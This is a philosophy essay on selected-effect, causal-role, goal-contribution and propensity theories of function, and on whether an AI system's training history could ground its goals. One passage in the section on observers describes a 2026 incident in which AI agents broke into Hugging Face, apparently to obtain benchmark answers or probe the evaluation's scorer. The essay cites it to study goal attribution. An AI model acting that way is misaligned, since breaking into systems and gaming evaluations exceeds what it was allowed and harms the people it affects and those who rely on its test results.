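# Selected-effect functions and whether a training history can give an AI system goals

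## What it means for a function or goal to depend on an observer

In biology, the function of a part is what the part is for. The function of the heart is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but making it does not seem to be one of the heart's functions. Whether a heart is good or defective depends on how well it pumps, not on how loudly it thumps. A heart that pumps badly fails to do what it is supposed to do, and philosophers call such a failure a malfunction.

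A list of causes and effects does not obviously include what a heart is "supposed to" do. Pumping and noise are both effects of the heartbeat, and a complete physical description would include both without marking either as the heart's purpose. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, observes that people speak of better and worse hearts but not of better and worse stones, unless someone has put a stone to use. Pumping might be the heart's function because people value survival and pumping serves it, or because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed, and hearts exist today for that reason. Selected-effect theories of function give the second explanation, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, counts them as a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. Some philosophers now ask whether a similar explanation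 holds for machines, so that how engineers trained an AI system would determine what the system is for, or even what it is trying to do.

### Observer-relative facts

A feature is observer-relative if a thing has it only because of how someone describes, uses or interprets it. Money is the standard example. A twenty-dollar bill is worth twenty dollars only because people treat it as money. Similarly, a stone is a doorstop only because someone uses it as one, though it would have the same mass and chemical composition if no one were around.

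Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, offers a rough test for whether a fact depends on an observer: could it have existed if there had never been any conscious agents? The gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon could have, but a twenty-dollar bill could not. Searle calls the test rough because it gives the wrong result for minds. Thoughts and attitudes require someone to have them, yet they are not relative to an observer. A shopper who thinks "this is a twenty-dollar bill" has that thought whatever anybody else says about her. Human goals are plausibly independent of observers in the same way. Much of the dispute is over whether an AI system's goals are too, or whether they depend on observers as the bill does.

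An observer-relative function would not exist without observers, but people can still be wrong about it. Anyone who takes a bill for a bus ticket is mistaken. Searle insists that a screwdriver's being a screwdriver is an objectively ascertainable fact, although it is a fact only because people make and use the thing as one. He holds that every function is observer-relative, including the heart's, and grants that many people disagree with him.

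### Coming from a purpose and existing under an interpretation

A hammer is for driving nails because people made it for that. Its function is derived, meaning that it comes from another agent's purposes, whereas an original function does not. In Ramana, Steve and John's *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Steve uses this distinction to separate hammers from living systems.

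A reader's comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay about purpose, meaning and an imagined man with no past, distinguishes between "original" and "intrinsic". Something is original if no other mind's purposes brought it about, and intrinsic if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The commenter says that writers on the meaning of thoughts persistently confuse the two, and suggests that the same distinction applies to purposes. On this view, a function could come from somebody's purposes and still not depend on anyone's interpretation.

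The doorstop depends on its user in both ways. The user's purpose gave the stone its job, and the stone loses that job when the user loses interest. Suppose, by contrast, that for many generations shepherds bred from the dogs that were best at circling a flock. Their descendants' disposition to circle exists because of the shepherds' purposes, so if it has a function, that function is derived. But the breeding is now in the past, and a later owner cannot change it by calling the dog a pet. If that history gives the disposition its function, the function came from other agents but doesn't need an interpreter to persist.

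Tools are harder to classify. In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, Miller stresses that designers deliberately give a screwdriver its shape and size, and he finds Searle's claim that its being an artefact is observer-relative "either false or trivial". It is also unclear whether a hammer gains a new function, and whether it loses its old one, when a carpenter starts using it only to hold a door open. Steve thinks most philosophers would say that there is no deep fact here and that the answer depends entirely on our intentions. Ramana replies that the hammer had the doorstop function all along.

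One can now see how little follows from the observation that people build AI systems. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) likens the ends of such systems to the function of a bed, which does not arise from the nature of wood, and contrasts them with the growth of an oak, which does arise from what an oak is. Developers impose the ends from outside, through training and deployment. Even if this is correct, it shows only that the ends are derived. A goal that training had put into a system might still be there whatever anyone chose to say about it, as the dog's disposition to circle is. (Some philosophers distrust the contrast itself: Daniel Dennett, as *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) reads him, appears to deny that even human thoughts have their meaning originally.)

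### Two observers, one system

If "this system has goal G" is only a convenient description, two observers may describe the same system differently without either being wrong. That would be a problem for anyone trying to find out why an AI system misbehaved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's account that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and to trace how training and deployment had produced them. METR published its own investigation in August and judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to obtain the answer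 keys. An engineer who wants to prevent a recurrence needs to know which account is right, and this assumes that one of them is.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt the presupposition. They start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this goal" predicts its behaviour well. For example, if a mouse in a maze keeps heading for the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its turns. But so do the hypotheses that it wants to stave off hunger, to get this particular piece, or to claim the cheese now and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several descriptions of a system's goal can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context, and that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a modelling framework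 fits the system.

The mouse example by itself shows only that the behaviour seen so far leaves the goal open, which is a weaker claim than that there is no fact about the goal. An experimenter could swap the cheese for another piece, or move it to a new maze, and some of the rival descriptions would start to predict badly.

Even the weaker claim causes difficulty in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still reached the goal in nearly every run, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves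 went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, but the results are consistent with the model having either one goal and a tendency to be distracted, or two goals, one of them weak. They also write that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems".

Evidence from inside a system may help. Arghal and colleagues decoded a coarse map of the grid from the model's internal activity, with approximate cues to the positions of the model and the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard used a different method. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then tested whether a classifier could identify the task from a network's raw internal numbers. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in networks, though they allow that the classifier's limitations might explain the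 result. They knew which task each network had learned because they had run the training.

Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more hopeful that there are facts to find about what a system believes and desires. He argues that we should be able to work these out given a complete theory of what gives mental states their content and complete knowledge of the system's algorithm and relevant surroundings. On this view, our disagreements reflect the lack of such a theory, though they may also reflect our own habits. According to the survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), simple patterns of motion are enough to give people an impression of purpose, and people can attribute intentions to a computer because of their own dispositions rather than its capacities.

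### The historical proposal and the vocabulary of training

The proposal to be tested is that a system's history, rather than an observer's description of it, fixes its goal. Butlin gives the general idea that an entity's origins in learning or selection can ground standards of success for what it does. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a more exact version, on which an outcome of behaviour is a success if outcomes of that kind, in the system's past, helped to create or reinforce the disposition to behave in that way. If this is right, people who disagree about what an AI system is after can be wrong, because the answer depends on what happened in training.

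Philosophers usually take the historical process to be natural selection. Organisms in a population differ, and they pass many of their differences on to their offspring. Traits whose effects help their bearers leave more offspring than others become more common over the generations, while traits with worse effects tend to die out. What earlier instances of a trait did can therefore explain why the trait is common today.

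Current AI systems have a different sort of past. The core of such a system is a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. What the function does depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large language model has billions of weights. Their values typically start out random, and training adjusts them without anyone choosing them by hand.

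Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. Gradient descent is the usual method for bringing it down. For each weight w, the computer works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss L would rise if w increased slightly, and then moves w a small step the other way:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy network has a single weight, w = 5, and its loss is (w − 3)². The loss is then 4 and the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. Further steps bring w closer to 3. In a real network, the computer repeatedly applies the rule to all the weights together, with fresh examples each time.

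In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. Butlin describes AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories. The training algorithm compares its probabilities for each image with the correct label, then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights so that label is more likely next time. Language models are first trained in much the same way, except that the right answer is the next word in a text.

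In reinforcement learning, a system observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward instead of being shown the right answer. The reward is a number that may be positive, negative or zero. The system's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to change the policy so that the total reward over time tends to go up. If the policy is a neural network, this means changing its weights. Butlin's example is a system that learned to play Atari video games with the game score as its reward. An action may bring no immediate reward but still be necessary for a high score later, so the algorithm has to credit earlier actions for later rewards. Developers also use reinforcement learning to refine language models that have already learned to predict text, with rewards that reflect human judgements of their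 answers. Developers often stop training and run the system with its weights fixed. Its training history, the sequence of data, feedback and weight changes that produced the network, is then complete.

Selected-effect theories explain functions, but the proposal is about goals. A function is what a part or feature is supposed to do, as the heart is supposed to pump, while a goal is what a whole system acts to bring about. Butlin points out that the heart has a function but is not an agent.

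## The selected-effect definition of function

The modern debate about function largely starts from an article that Larry Wright published in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the work of the following twenty years as refinement of Wright's idea, which was that to state a thing's function is to explain why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the version from his 1976 book, which has two clauses. X has the function Z if and only if:

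1. Z results from X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

If X is the heart and Z is pumping blood, both clauses hold, since blood circulates because hearts are there, and hearts are there because they pump it. If Z is making a thumping noise, the first clause still holds but the second fails, because the noise does not explain why animals have hearts. Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, so he meant "does" to be tenseless. For example, a corkscrew may be in the drawer because it will one day open a bottle.

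Many things are there because of what they do but have no function. Christopher Boorse gave the best-known example in 1976. A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose, and the hose springs a leak. He notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. Gas escapes because the leak is there, and the leak is still there because gas escapes through it. Both of Wright's clauses therefore hold, but nobody would say that the leak is for releasing gas.

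Wright later conceded a similar counterexample. A man grips a pole, the grip lets an electric current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. On the original formula, the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright responded by requiring that the effect be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect. Most of his successors instead required a history of selection, which excludes a leak that happens to prevent its own repair, because the leak has not gone through any process of selection.

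### Copying and selection

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) summarises a definition that takes up two chapters of Ruth Millikan's 1984 book. Roughly, a thing has F as a proper function if (1) it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that performed F partly because of the properties it copies from them, and (2) it exists because they performed F. A newborn foal's heart meets both conditions, because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped to spread the genes that build hearts. Boorse's leak meets neither, because it is not a copy of any earlier leak and so cannot be explained by what earlier leaks did.

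Millikan also lets a thing acquire a proper function from whatever produced it. *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford 2013) illustrates this with the chameleon. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has a long ancestry, and its proper function is to match the chameleon's skin to the surface it is on, which hides it from predators. On an unfamiliar surface, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed. The new pattern has no ancestors, but it still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because a mechanism with that function produced it as a means of doing so. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. Unlike a hammer's function, it derives from a mechanism that is not an agent and has no purposes.

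Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which she offered for physiology, is narrower and names natural selection as the process. On her definition, the proper function of an organism's part is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. The genotype here means the genes that give rise to the part. Inclusive fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Neander's wording would not cover a word, a custom or a learned habit, all of which can have proper functions on Millikan's definition.

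Both definitions explain how a trait can exist because of one of its effects, even though an effect cannot bring about its own cause. On the leading hypothesis, for example, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, answers that earlier stripes did the deterring. Striped zebras therefore out-reproduced plain ones, which is why there are striped zebras today. Stripes also entertain tourists on safari, but that is not one of their functions, because it did not help bring about today's striped zebras.

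A common objection to the selected-effect definition is that people knew the heart's function long before they knew about natural selection. William Harvey discovered it more than two hundred years before Darwin published his theory, so he can hardly have meant that natural selection had favoured hearts for pumping. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, as chemists do when they define water as H₂O, and not describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". This seems a good reply, but it means that defenders must justify the definition by what it explains and cannot simply appeal to how we talk.

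### A heart that pumps better and beats louder

A small calculation shows what selection does and does not explain. Suppose half of a population has a variant of the heart that pumps slightly better. Each animal with the variant leaves 1.10 offspring, on average, for every 1.00 that an animal with an ordinary heart leaves, and offspring have the same kind of heart as their parent. If p is the variant's share of the population in one generation, its share in the next is

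p′ = 1.10p / (1.10p + 1.00(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, this gives 0.55/1.05, or 52.4%. The ratio of variant hearts to ordinary ones starts at 1 to 1 and grows by a factor of 1.10 each generation. After twenty generations it is 1.10²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, which gives the variant a share of about 87%.

Suppose the variant also beats more loudly, because the thicker muscle that helps it pump better also makes it noisier. Loud hearts then also go from 50% to 52.4% in one generation and to about 87% in twenty. Someone who had only the frequencies could not tell whether selection was favouring strength or noise.

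The variant heart spreads because it pumps better, and its noise is a by-product. We can see this by changing one effect while keeping the other fixed. A silent heart that pumped as well as the variant would still have a fitness of 1.10 and would spread just as fast. A loud heart that pumped no better than an ordinary one would have a fitness of 1.00, so its share would stay at 50%. A heart that thumped without pumping would kill its owner.

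Elliott Sober introduced the standard terms for this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). There is selection *for* the property that causes success, and selection *of* whatever has that property, including any features that come with it. He illustrated this with a child's toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but for being small. Likewise, there was selection of loud hearts, but for better pumping. On the selected-effect theory, an effect can be a function only if there was selection for it.

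The theory has to distinguish features that were selected for from features that were merely inherited. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, point out that animals inherit the red colour of heart muscle as reliably as its power to pump. If a feature had a function merely because a surviving lineage passed it down, being red would be a function of the heart. They direct this criticism only at what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which do not require selection for a feature. The criticism does not apply to versions that do require it, because redness was not selected for. A heart of another colour that pumped equally well would have done equally well.

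The imagined changes work here because noise and pumping can occur separately. Pumping blood is much harder to separate from delivering oxygen, since hearts delivered oxygen by pumping blood. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar difficulty about what a frog's eye is supposed to detect when the frog snaps at a fly.

The calculation explains why 87% of the animals have the variant, but it doesn't obviously explain why any particular animal does. In a later reply to critics, Garson asks why an individual zebra, Amadi, has stripes, and he suspects that the answer lies entirely in Amadi's inheritance and development. He thinks that when biologists say what stripes are for, they are explaining a fact about zebras in general.

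The calculation started with half the population carrying the variant, but presumably it first appeared in one animal, through a mutation. In that animal, the extra pumping power had not yet been selected for, so on this theory it was not yet a function, however much it helped. García-Valdecasas and Deacon find this counterintuitive and ask whether such a trait would only become functional in a later generation. Selected-effect theorists have to accept something like this. The problem is smaller than it looks in this case, since the first animal's heart already had the function of pumping because of the hearts before it, and only the improvement was new. The problem would be harder for a wholly new organ.

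### Malfunction

A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Wright's formula does not seem to allow for this, because its first clause requires the effect to result from the thing's being there. No pumping results from this heart, so under the formula it apparently lacks that function. Later selected-effect theorists therefore drop the first clause and base the heart's function on what earlier hearts did, which a defect in this one cannot change.

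According to Garson, whether a trait has a function, and which one, depends on its history, while whether it can perform that function depends on its present condition. He compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock. A rock is igneous because it formed from molten material, whatever its present temperature.

Millikan's examples of things that fail to perform their functions include a can opener that will not open a can, however hard one forces it, and a mating display that fails to attract a mate. Failure can even be normal. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are sperm today.

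Philosophers often call functions "normative" because of this, but most selected-effect theorists mean only that malfunction is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. For example, a tapeworm's hooks are for gripping its host's gut, so hooks that slip are malfunctioning, even though the host benefits.

If the theory is correct, Searle is wrong that even the heart's function is relative to an observer. Garson regards this as central. Whether the heart's noise is a function or a by-product depends on what happened to earlier hearts, not on our interests or values. He thinks the same is true when minds take part in the selection, as when peahens choose mates.

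### Traits that have outlived their use

Penguins' flippers and emus' tiny wings both descend from wings that were selected for flight. If any selection in a trait's past could determine its function, then penguins' flippers would be for flying, and all of them would be malfunctioning.

Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith dealt with this problem in the early 1990s by restricting the relevant history to the recent past. On Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" theory, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. Penguins no longer fly, so they have presumably kept their flippers because the flippers help them swim. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe the ostrich's wings, which no longer lift the bird but help with balance and display. If selection has recently kept the wings for those effects, those are their functions, and nothing is wrong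 with an ostrich that cannot fly.

"Recently" is vague, so Griffiths proposed a period long enough that we would expect the trait to have begun to degenerate if it had been contributing nothing to fitness. So the length of the period depends on the trait and the lineage, and a trait can lose its function without changing. When fish first colonise a dark cave, their eyes may be as good as their ancestors' were, but in time sight will no longer explain why the fish have kept them. If a fish is born blind after that, its blindness is not a malfunction.

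The amendment seems to create a new problem for successful traits, which could lose their functions once they have almost no rivals left to out-compete. If the heart variant keeps its advantage for a hundred generations, its share passes 99.99%. Selection continues even then, because hearts still mutate and animals with bad new hearts leave fewer offspring. This maintenance selection is enough to preserve the function, but it would cease if there were no variation for a while. Schwartz suggested in 1999 that in such periods a trait should keep its function as long as it remains useful. This is sensible, but it is a concession, because function then depends partly on present usefulness and not only on history.

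Neander and Alex Rosenberg (2012) reached a similar result by a different route. They divide a trait's line of descent into segments wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. The trait has the function of producing that effect only if there was selection for it within the trait's own segment. They also used this procedure to respond to a charge of circularity. According to the charge, we can only tell that a misshapen organ is a heart by its function, but we can only tell its function from the history of hearts. Neander and Rosenberg identify the organ by its descent, which does not presuppose a function.

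### Selection without reproduction

Natural selection takes generations, but animals learn much of what they do within a lifetime. Garson gives the example of an infant that tries various cries, finds that a particularly piercing one brings its father, and comes to use that cry more than the others. Many selected-effect theorists, including Millikan, say that the cry acquires a function because its past effects explain why the infant now makes it.

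Millikan can say this because she thinks later performances of a learned behaviour are copies of earlier ones. Garson doubts that this is the best description. It may be more accurate to say that the infant has several dispositions to cry in different ways, and that one of them lasts while the others fade. If that is right, nothing has reproduced. He therefore proposes a generalized selected effects theory, on which a trait's function is whatever activity contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some members of the population last longer than others.

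The main evidence that nature contains such cases comes from the brain. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one does, because the connections, or synapses, compete and all but one withdraw. In the 1960s, Wiesel and Hubel found what looks like a similar competition in the visual cortex of kittens. Most neurons there normally respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one eye from birth, within a few months most of them respond only to the other eye, and this remains true after the cover comes off.

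The synapses serving the covered eye seem to be lost only when active synapses are there to drive them out. If the experimenter deprives both eyes, the neurons go on responding to both. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, because carrying it allowed them to survive.

Garson bases his argument for the theory on three things we want from any theory of function, not on how closely selection among synapses resembles evolution. Such a theory should distinguish functions from lucky accidents (noses hold up glasses, but that isn't what noses are for), show how a function can explain why a trait exists, and allow for malfunction. Selection among synapses meets all three requirements, just as natural selection does. Garson argues that anyone who accepts the traditional theory for these reasons should also accept the generalized one, because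 requiring copying adds nothing.

Defenders of copying reply that Millikan's theory can already account for the functions of synapses. The brain's capacity to prune its connections evolved, so that capacity has a proper function, and the arrangements it produces have derived proper functions, as the chameleon's new pattern does. Brandon Conley makes this argument against Garson, and *Populations of Neurons and Rocks* (Roloff 2023) also argues against generalizing the theory. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but thinks it needlessly roundabout to trace every new function in the brain back to evolution.

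On the derived route, what a brain acquires in learning gets its function from the purpose for which learning evolved, whereas on Garson's theory, learning can create a function that is unrelated to that purpose or even opposed to it. For example, the brain's reward system might have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex and the learned function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. Harriet Fagerberg has objected that a theory should not generate such conflicts. Garson thinks they are a real and interesting possibility, and that the traditional theory generates them too, because selection can favour a trait in individuals while opposing it in groups. The difference between the two approaches matters most for things that learn but did not evolve, since they have no evolved capacity from which a learned trait could derive its function.

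Garson does not count every kind of learning as selection. Some synapses grow stronger under Hebb's rule, which says that two neurons become more likely to fire together after one has repeatedly activated the other. One synapse can grow stronger this way without another growing weaker. Garson holds that Hebb's rule alone creates no new functions, although it may amplify existing ones.

### Rocks on a beach

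The generalized theory appears to give functions to things that plainly have none. Rocks on a beach vary in hardness, and waves wear away the soft ones first. The hard rocks last longer because they are hard, so under the theory, resisting erosion should be a function of their hardness, and a hard rock that crumbled would be malfunctioning. Justine Kingsbury raised this case in 2008, and critics have been adding to it since.

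Garson's first answer relied on the words "within a population". The members of a population affect one another's chances, but a rock on a beach erodes at its own rate regardless of the others. Neander then suggested piling up the rocks so that the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that in a real population each member affects many others, while a rock in a pile affects only its neighbours. He imagined ten rocks in a pyramid, with rows of four, three, two and one. Of the 45 possible pairs, only 18 touch, which gives a "linkage" of 18/45, or 0.4. The pile would not count as a population if a population had to have a linkage above 0.5.

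But 0.5 is an arbitrary threshold, and a referee pointed out that a whole brain region would score only about 0.08 by the same measure. Garson responded that the relevant population is only the synapses competing for a single target, where the linkage is nearly perfect. The measure still did not protect the theory from counterexamples. Peter Schulte described a rockfall in which all the rocks smash into one another on the way down, and Conley gave the example of rocks left in a rock tumbler.

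Schulte also suggested a repair. He noticed that a hard rock gains nothing by wearing down a soft one, and even wears itself down a little. But when two hungry mice run for the same pellet, the same act benefits the faster mouse and harms the slower one. Garson's revised theory adopts a modified form of this idea. It defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because their use of a shared resource affects the others' ability to use it. Mice compete for food and synapses for a place on a muscle fibre, but the tumbling rocks share no resource.

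This excludes the rocks, but it may have been designed only for that purpose. Pierrick Bourrat argued against Garson's earlier version, saying that biologists define populations in several ways and that Garson had simply picked one. He also asked why we should not accept that rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that populations defined by interactions are real features of the world, while "the wolves of Idaho" depends on where somebody draws a line. That is a reason to require interactions of some kind, but not a shared resource in particular. To justify requiring a shared resource, Garson relies mostly on the fact that biologists do not speak of malfunctioning rocks.

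His better defence is that accounts that require copying face the same problem. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, with variation and something like inheritance, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. The crystals and ball bearings reproduce, or at least are copied, but they don't seem to acquire functions in this way. Requiring copying again would therefore still leave a need for some further condition. Tim Lewens draws a more pessimistic conclusion from similar cases, that looking for a principled line between real and apparent functions is a waste of time.

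The shared-resource condition is harder to apply to learning, because an infant's different cries do not draw on a shared supply of something like food. Perhaps the resource is the infant's time, since the infant cannot give a piercing cry and a soft one at once, but this stretches the meaning of "resource" considerably.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a way to include learning without having to identify what competes with what. An outcome that a system produces, such as getting a hand to an object, is a stabilised function if its past consequences explain why the system is still disposed to produce it. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, as can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the survival of the individual organism that produces it. Shea adds that achieving an outcome counts as the system's task only if the outcome is also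 robust, which means that the system reaches it from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Reaching for a cup is robust in this sense because a person can do it from many starting positions and correct the movement if someone nudges the cup.

The robustness requirement excludes the rocks for a different reason: a hard rock survives the waves, but it does not adjust what it does in order to survive them. Shea's account also requires no population or rivals. Suppose an infant had only ever had one cry, and its father's arrival had strengthened the disposition to use it. Bringing the father could then be a stabilised function of the cry on Shea's account, but not on Garson's, because there was no other cry for it to outlast. This difference matters for any system, including a neural network, in which feedback changes a single set of dispositions step by step.

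## Accounts of function that leave history out

On a selected-effect theory, a heart malfunctions when it fails to do what earlier hearts were selected for doing. Philosophers who think history is irrelevant to function need another standard for malfunction, or must do without one. These philosophers disagree about whether the heart's function depends on an observer's choice, whether a heart can malfunction, and why pumping blood counts as its function but making noise does not.

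### Causal roles

Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that scientists refer to functions to explain how a system does something, not why its parts exist. One of his examples is an assembly line, which can make its product because each worker or machine can do a particular task and the tasks are organised. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is whatever he does that helps explain how the line makes the product.

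Cummins turns this into a definition. A part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of how s is able to do G, if and only if:

1. x is capable of doing F in s, and
2. A appropriately and adequately explains how s is able to do G, partly by appealing to x's ability to do F.

The circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. The usual explanation of how it does this appeals to the heart's ability to pump, so pumping is the heart's causal-role function. The definition of causal-role function does not mention ancestors, or even survival. Cummins thinks that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, enabling them to fly would still be a function of their wings, because flight would still need explaining.

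Cummins also argues that natural selection cannot explain why an organism has the parts it has. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. An organism has this sac because it inherited a genetic plan for it, and the mutations that produced the plan occurred regardless of what the sac would do. Selection can remove bad plans from a population but cannot alter them. Garson's question about Amadi the zebra raises the same difficulty, and a selected-effect theorist can answer both by saying that functions explain facts about populations. Cummins comes close to accepting this, since he grants that the vacuole's usefulness may explain why organisms of that sort still exist.

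His definition lets the analyst choose G. Once she has chosen, whether pumping helps to explain G is a matter of fact. But the heart has a function only relative to some such choice. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) cite Cummins for the view that functions are just effects that interest us, so that a kidney has one function for an anatomist and another for a chef. They object that the function of mist is plainly not to make rainbows, however much rainbows interest us.

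Cummins requires more of an analysis than that it be interesting. He considers the "circulatory noise" made by all the parts of the circulatory system together, which throbs because of the heart. One could analyse the system's ability to make a throbbing noise by citing the heart's ability to throb. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. Pumping, together with valves and vessels, explains something quite unlike pumping, but the heart's throb explains only the throb in the system's noise. He admits that this is a matter of degree and that philosophers may find it disappointing. He also accepts that if the sound of the heartbeat helped to explain some psychological trait, it would be quite natural to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

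Malfunction is a more serious problem, because the first clause of the definition requires x to be capable of doing F. A heart that cannot pump therefore lacks the function of pumping and cannot be failing to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some supporters of causal-role functions accept this and say biology can do without the concept of malfunction, while others say an abnormal part is just a statistically unusual one.

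Defenders can also point out that "capable" is vague. A failing heart may be able to pump well with medication but not under ordinary conditions. Many diseased hearts would then keep their function and still malfunction. This reply does not cover a heart that has permanently lost the ability, and it requires a way to determine which conditions are ordinary.

### Contributions to a goal

Christopher Boorse, who devised the example of the leaking hose, thought that functions are contributions to goals. He counted a system as directed at a goal if it adjusts its behavior to bring about the same result as circumstances change. A mammal that shivers when cold and sweats when hot is directed at a steady body temperature, whether or not it has any thoughts about temperature. In *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi trace to Boorse the view that a trait's function is its statistically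 normal contribution. For physiology, the relevant goals are the individual's survival and reproduction, and "normal" means typical of organisms of the same species, sex and age group.

This account gives the right result for the heart's noise, which has no function because it does not typically help anyone survive. It also depends less on an observer than Cummins's account does, because organisms really do regulate themselves. It still leaves some choice about which goals to count. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, list survival, reproduction, development and helping, and these can conflict. Cummins mentions salmon that die as a result of breeding, so their sex organs serve reproduction at the expense of survival.

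Appealing to what is typical sets a standard that an individual heart can fail to meet, but the standard changes with the population. If a virus blinded every member of a species, eyes that do not see would be typical, and by that standard none of them would be malfunctioning. One could avoid this by asking what has been typical over several generations, but function would then depend partly on the recent past. Boorse did not insist that broken things keep their functions. He held that opening cans may be the typical or intended function of a can opener that cannot open them, but is not its function without qualification.

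Supporters of the goal-contribution view say it handles new traits better than a selected-effect theory, on which such traits have no function at first. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of a bacterium with a mutation that lets it digest a new type of sugar. But the mutation would also lack a function on a version of the goal-contribution view that requires contributions to be typical of the species, because a single mutant is not typical. The example favours Dong and Piccinini's wording, which defines functions as "regular" contributions, if a contribution can be regular within one organism.

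This view takes a system's goals as given and derives its functions from them, so whatever its merits in biology, it cannot be used to derive the goals from the functions.

### Propensities

Bigelow and Pargetter think selected-effect theories repeat an old mistake about fitness. Critics of Darwin used to say that "the survival of the fittest" is empty because the fittest are just those that survive. The usual reply is that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A fit animal may die in a landslide, just as a fragile glass may never break. Because fitness is not the same as actual survival, it can help explain survival.

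They want functions to explain survival in the same way. A selected-effect theorist cannot say that a trait first spread because it had a certain function, since on that theory the trait acquires the function only through having spread. Bigelow and Pargetter therefore say that something has a biological function just when it gives the creature that has it a propensity that enhances its survival in its natural habitat. They leave the exact mathematics open, but the simplest version compares two probabilities:

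P(survival | trait, natural habitat) > P(survival | no trait, natural habitat)

On Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity theory, pumping is a function of hearts if it makes an organism more likely to survive, even on the day the first heart appears. Selected-effect theories deny that the first heart has this function, because it has no history of selection. They also imply that nothing would yet have a biological function in a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago, which Bigelow and Pargetter find hard to believe.

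The definition makes no reference to an observer, but it depends heavily on what counts as a "natural habitat". Bigelow and Pargetter say that when an environment suddenly changes, we go on treating the old one as the natural habitat for a while and eventually switch to the new one, with no sharp boundary. "Recently" is vague in much the same way in Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory. Animals in the five-minute-old world have no old environment. Their natural habitat might be wherever they are, but then the gills of a fish that comes into existence on dry land have no function.

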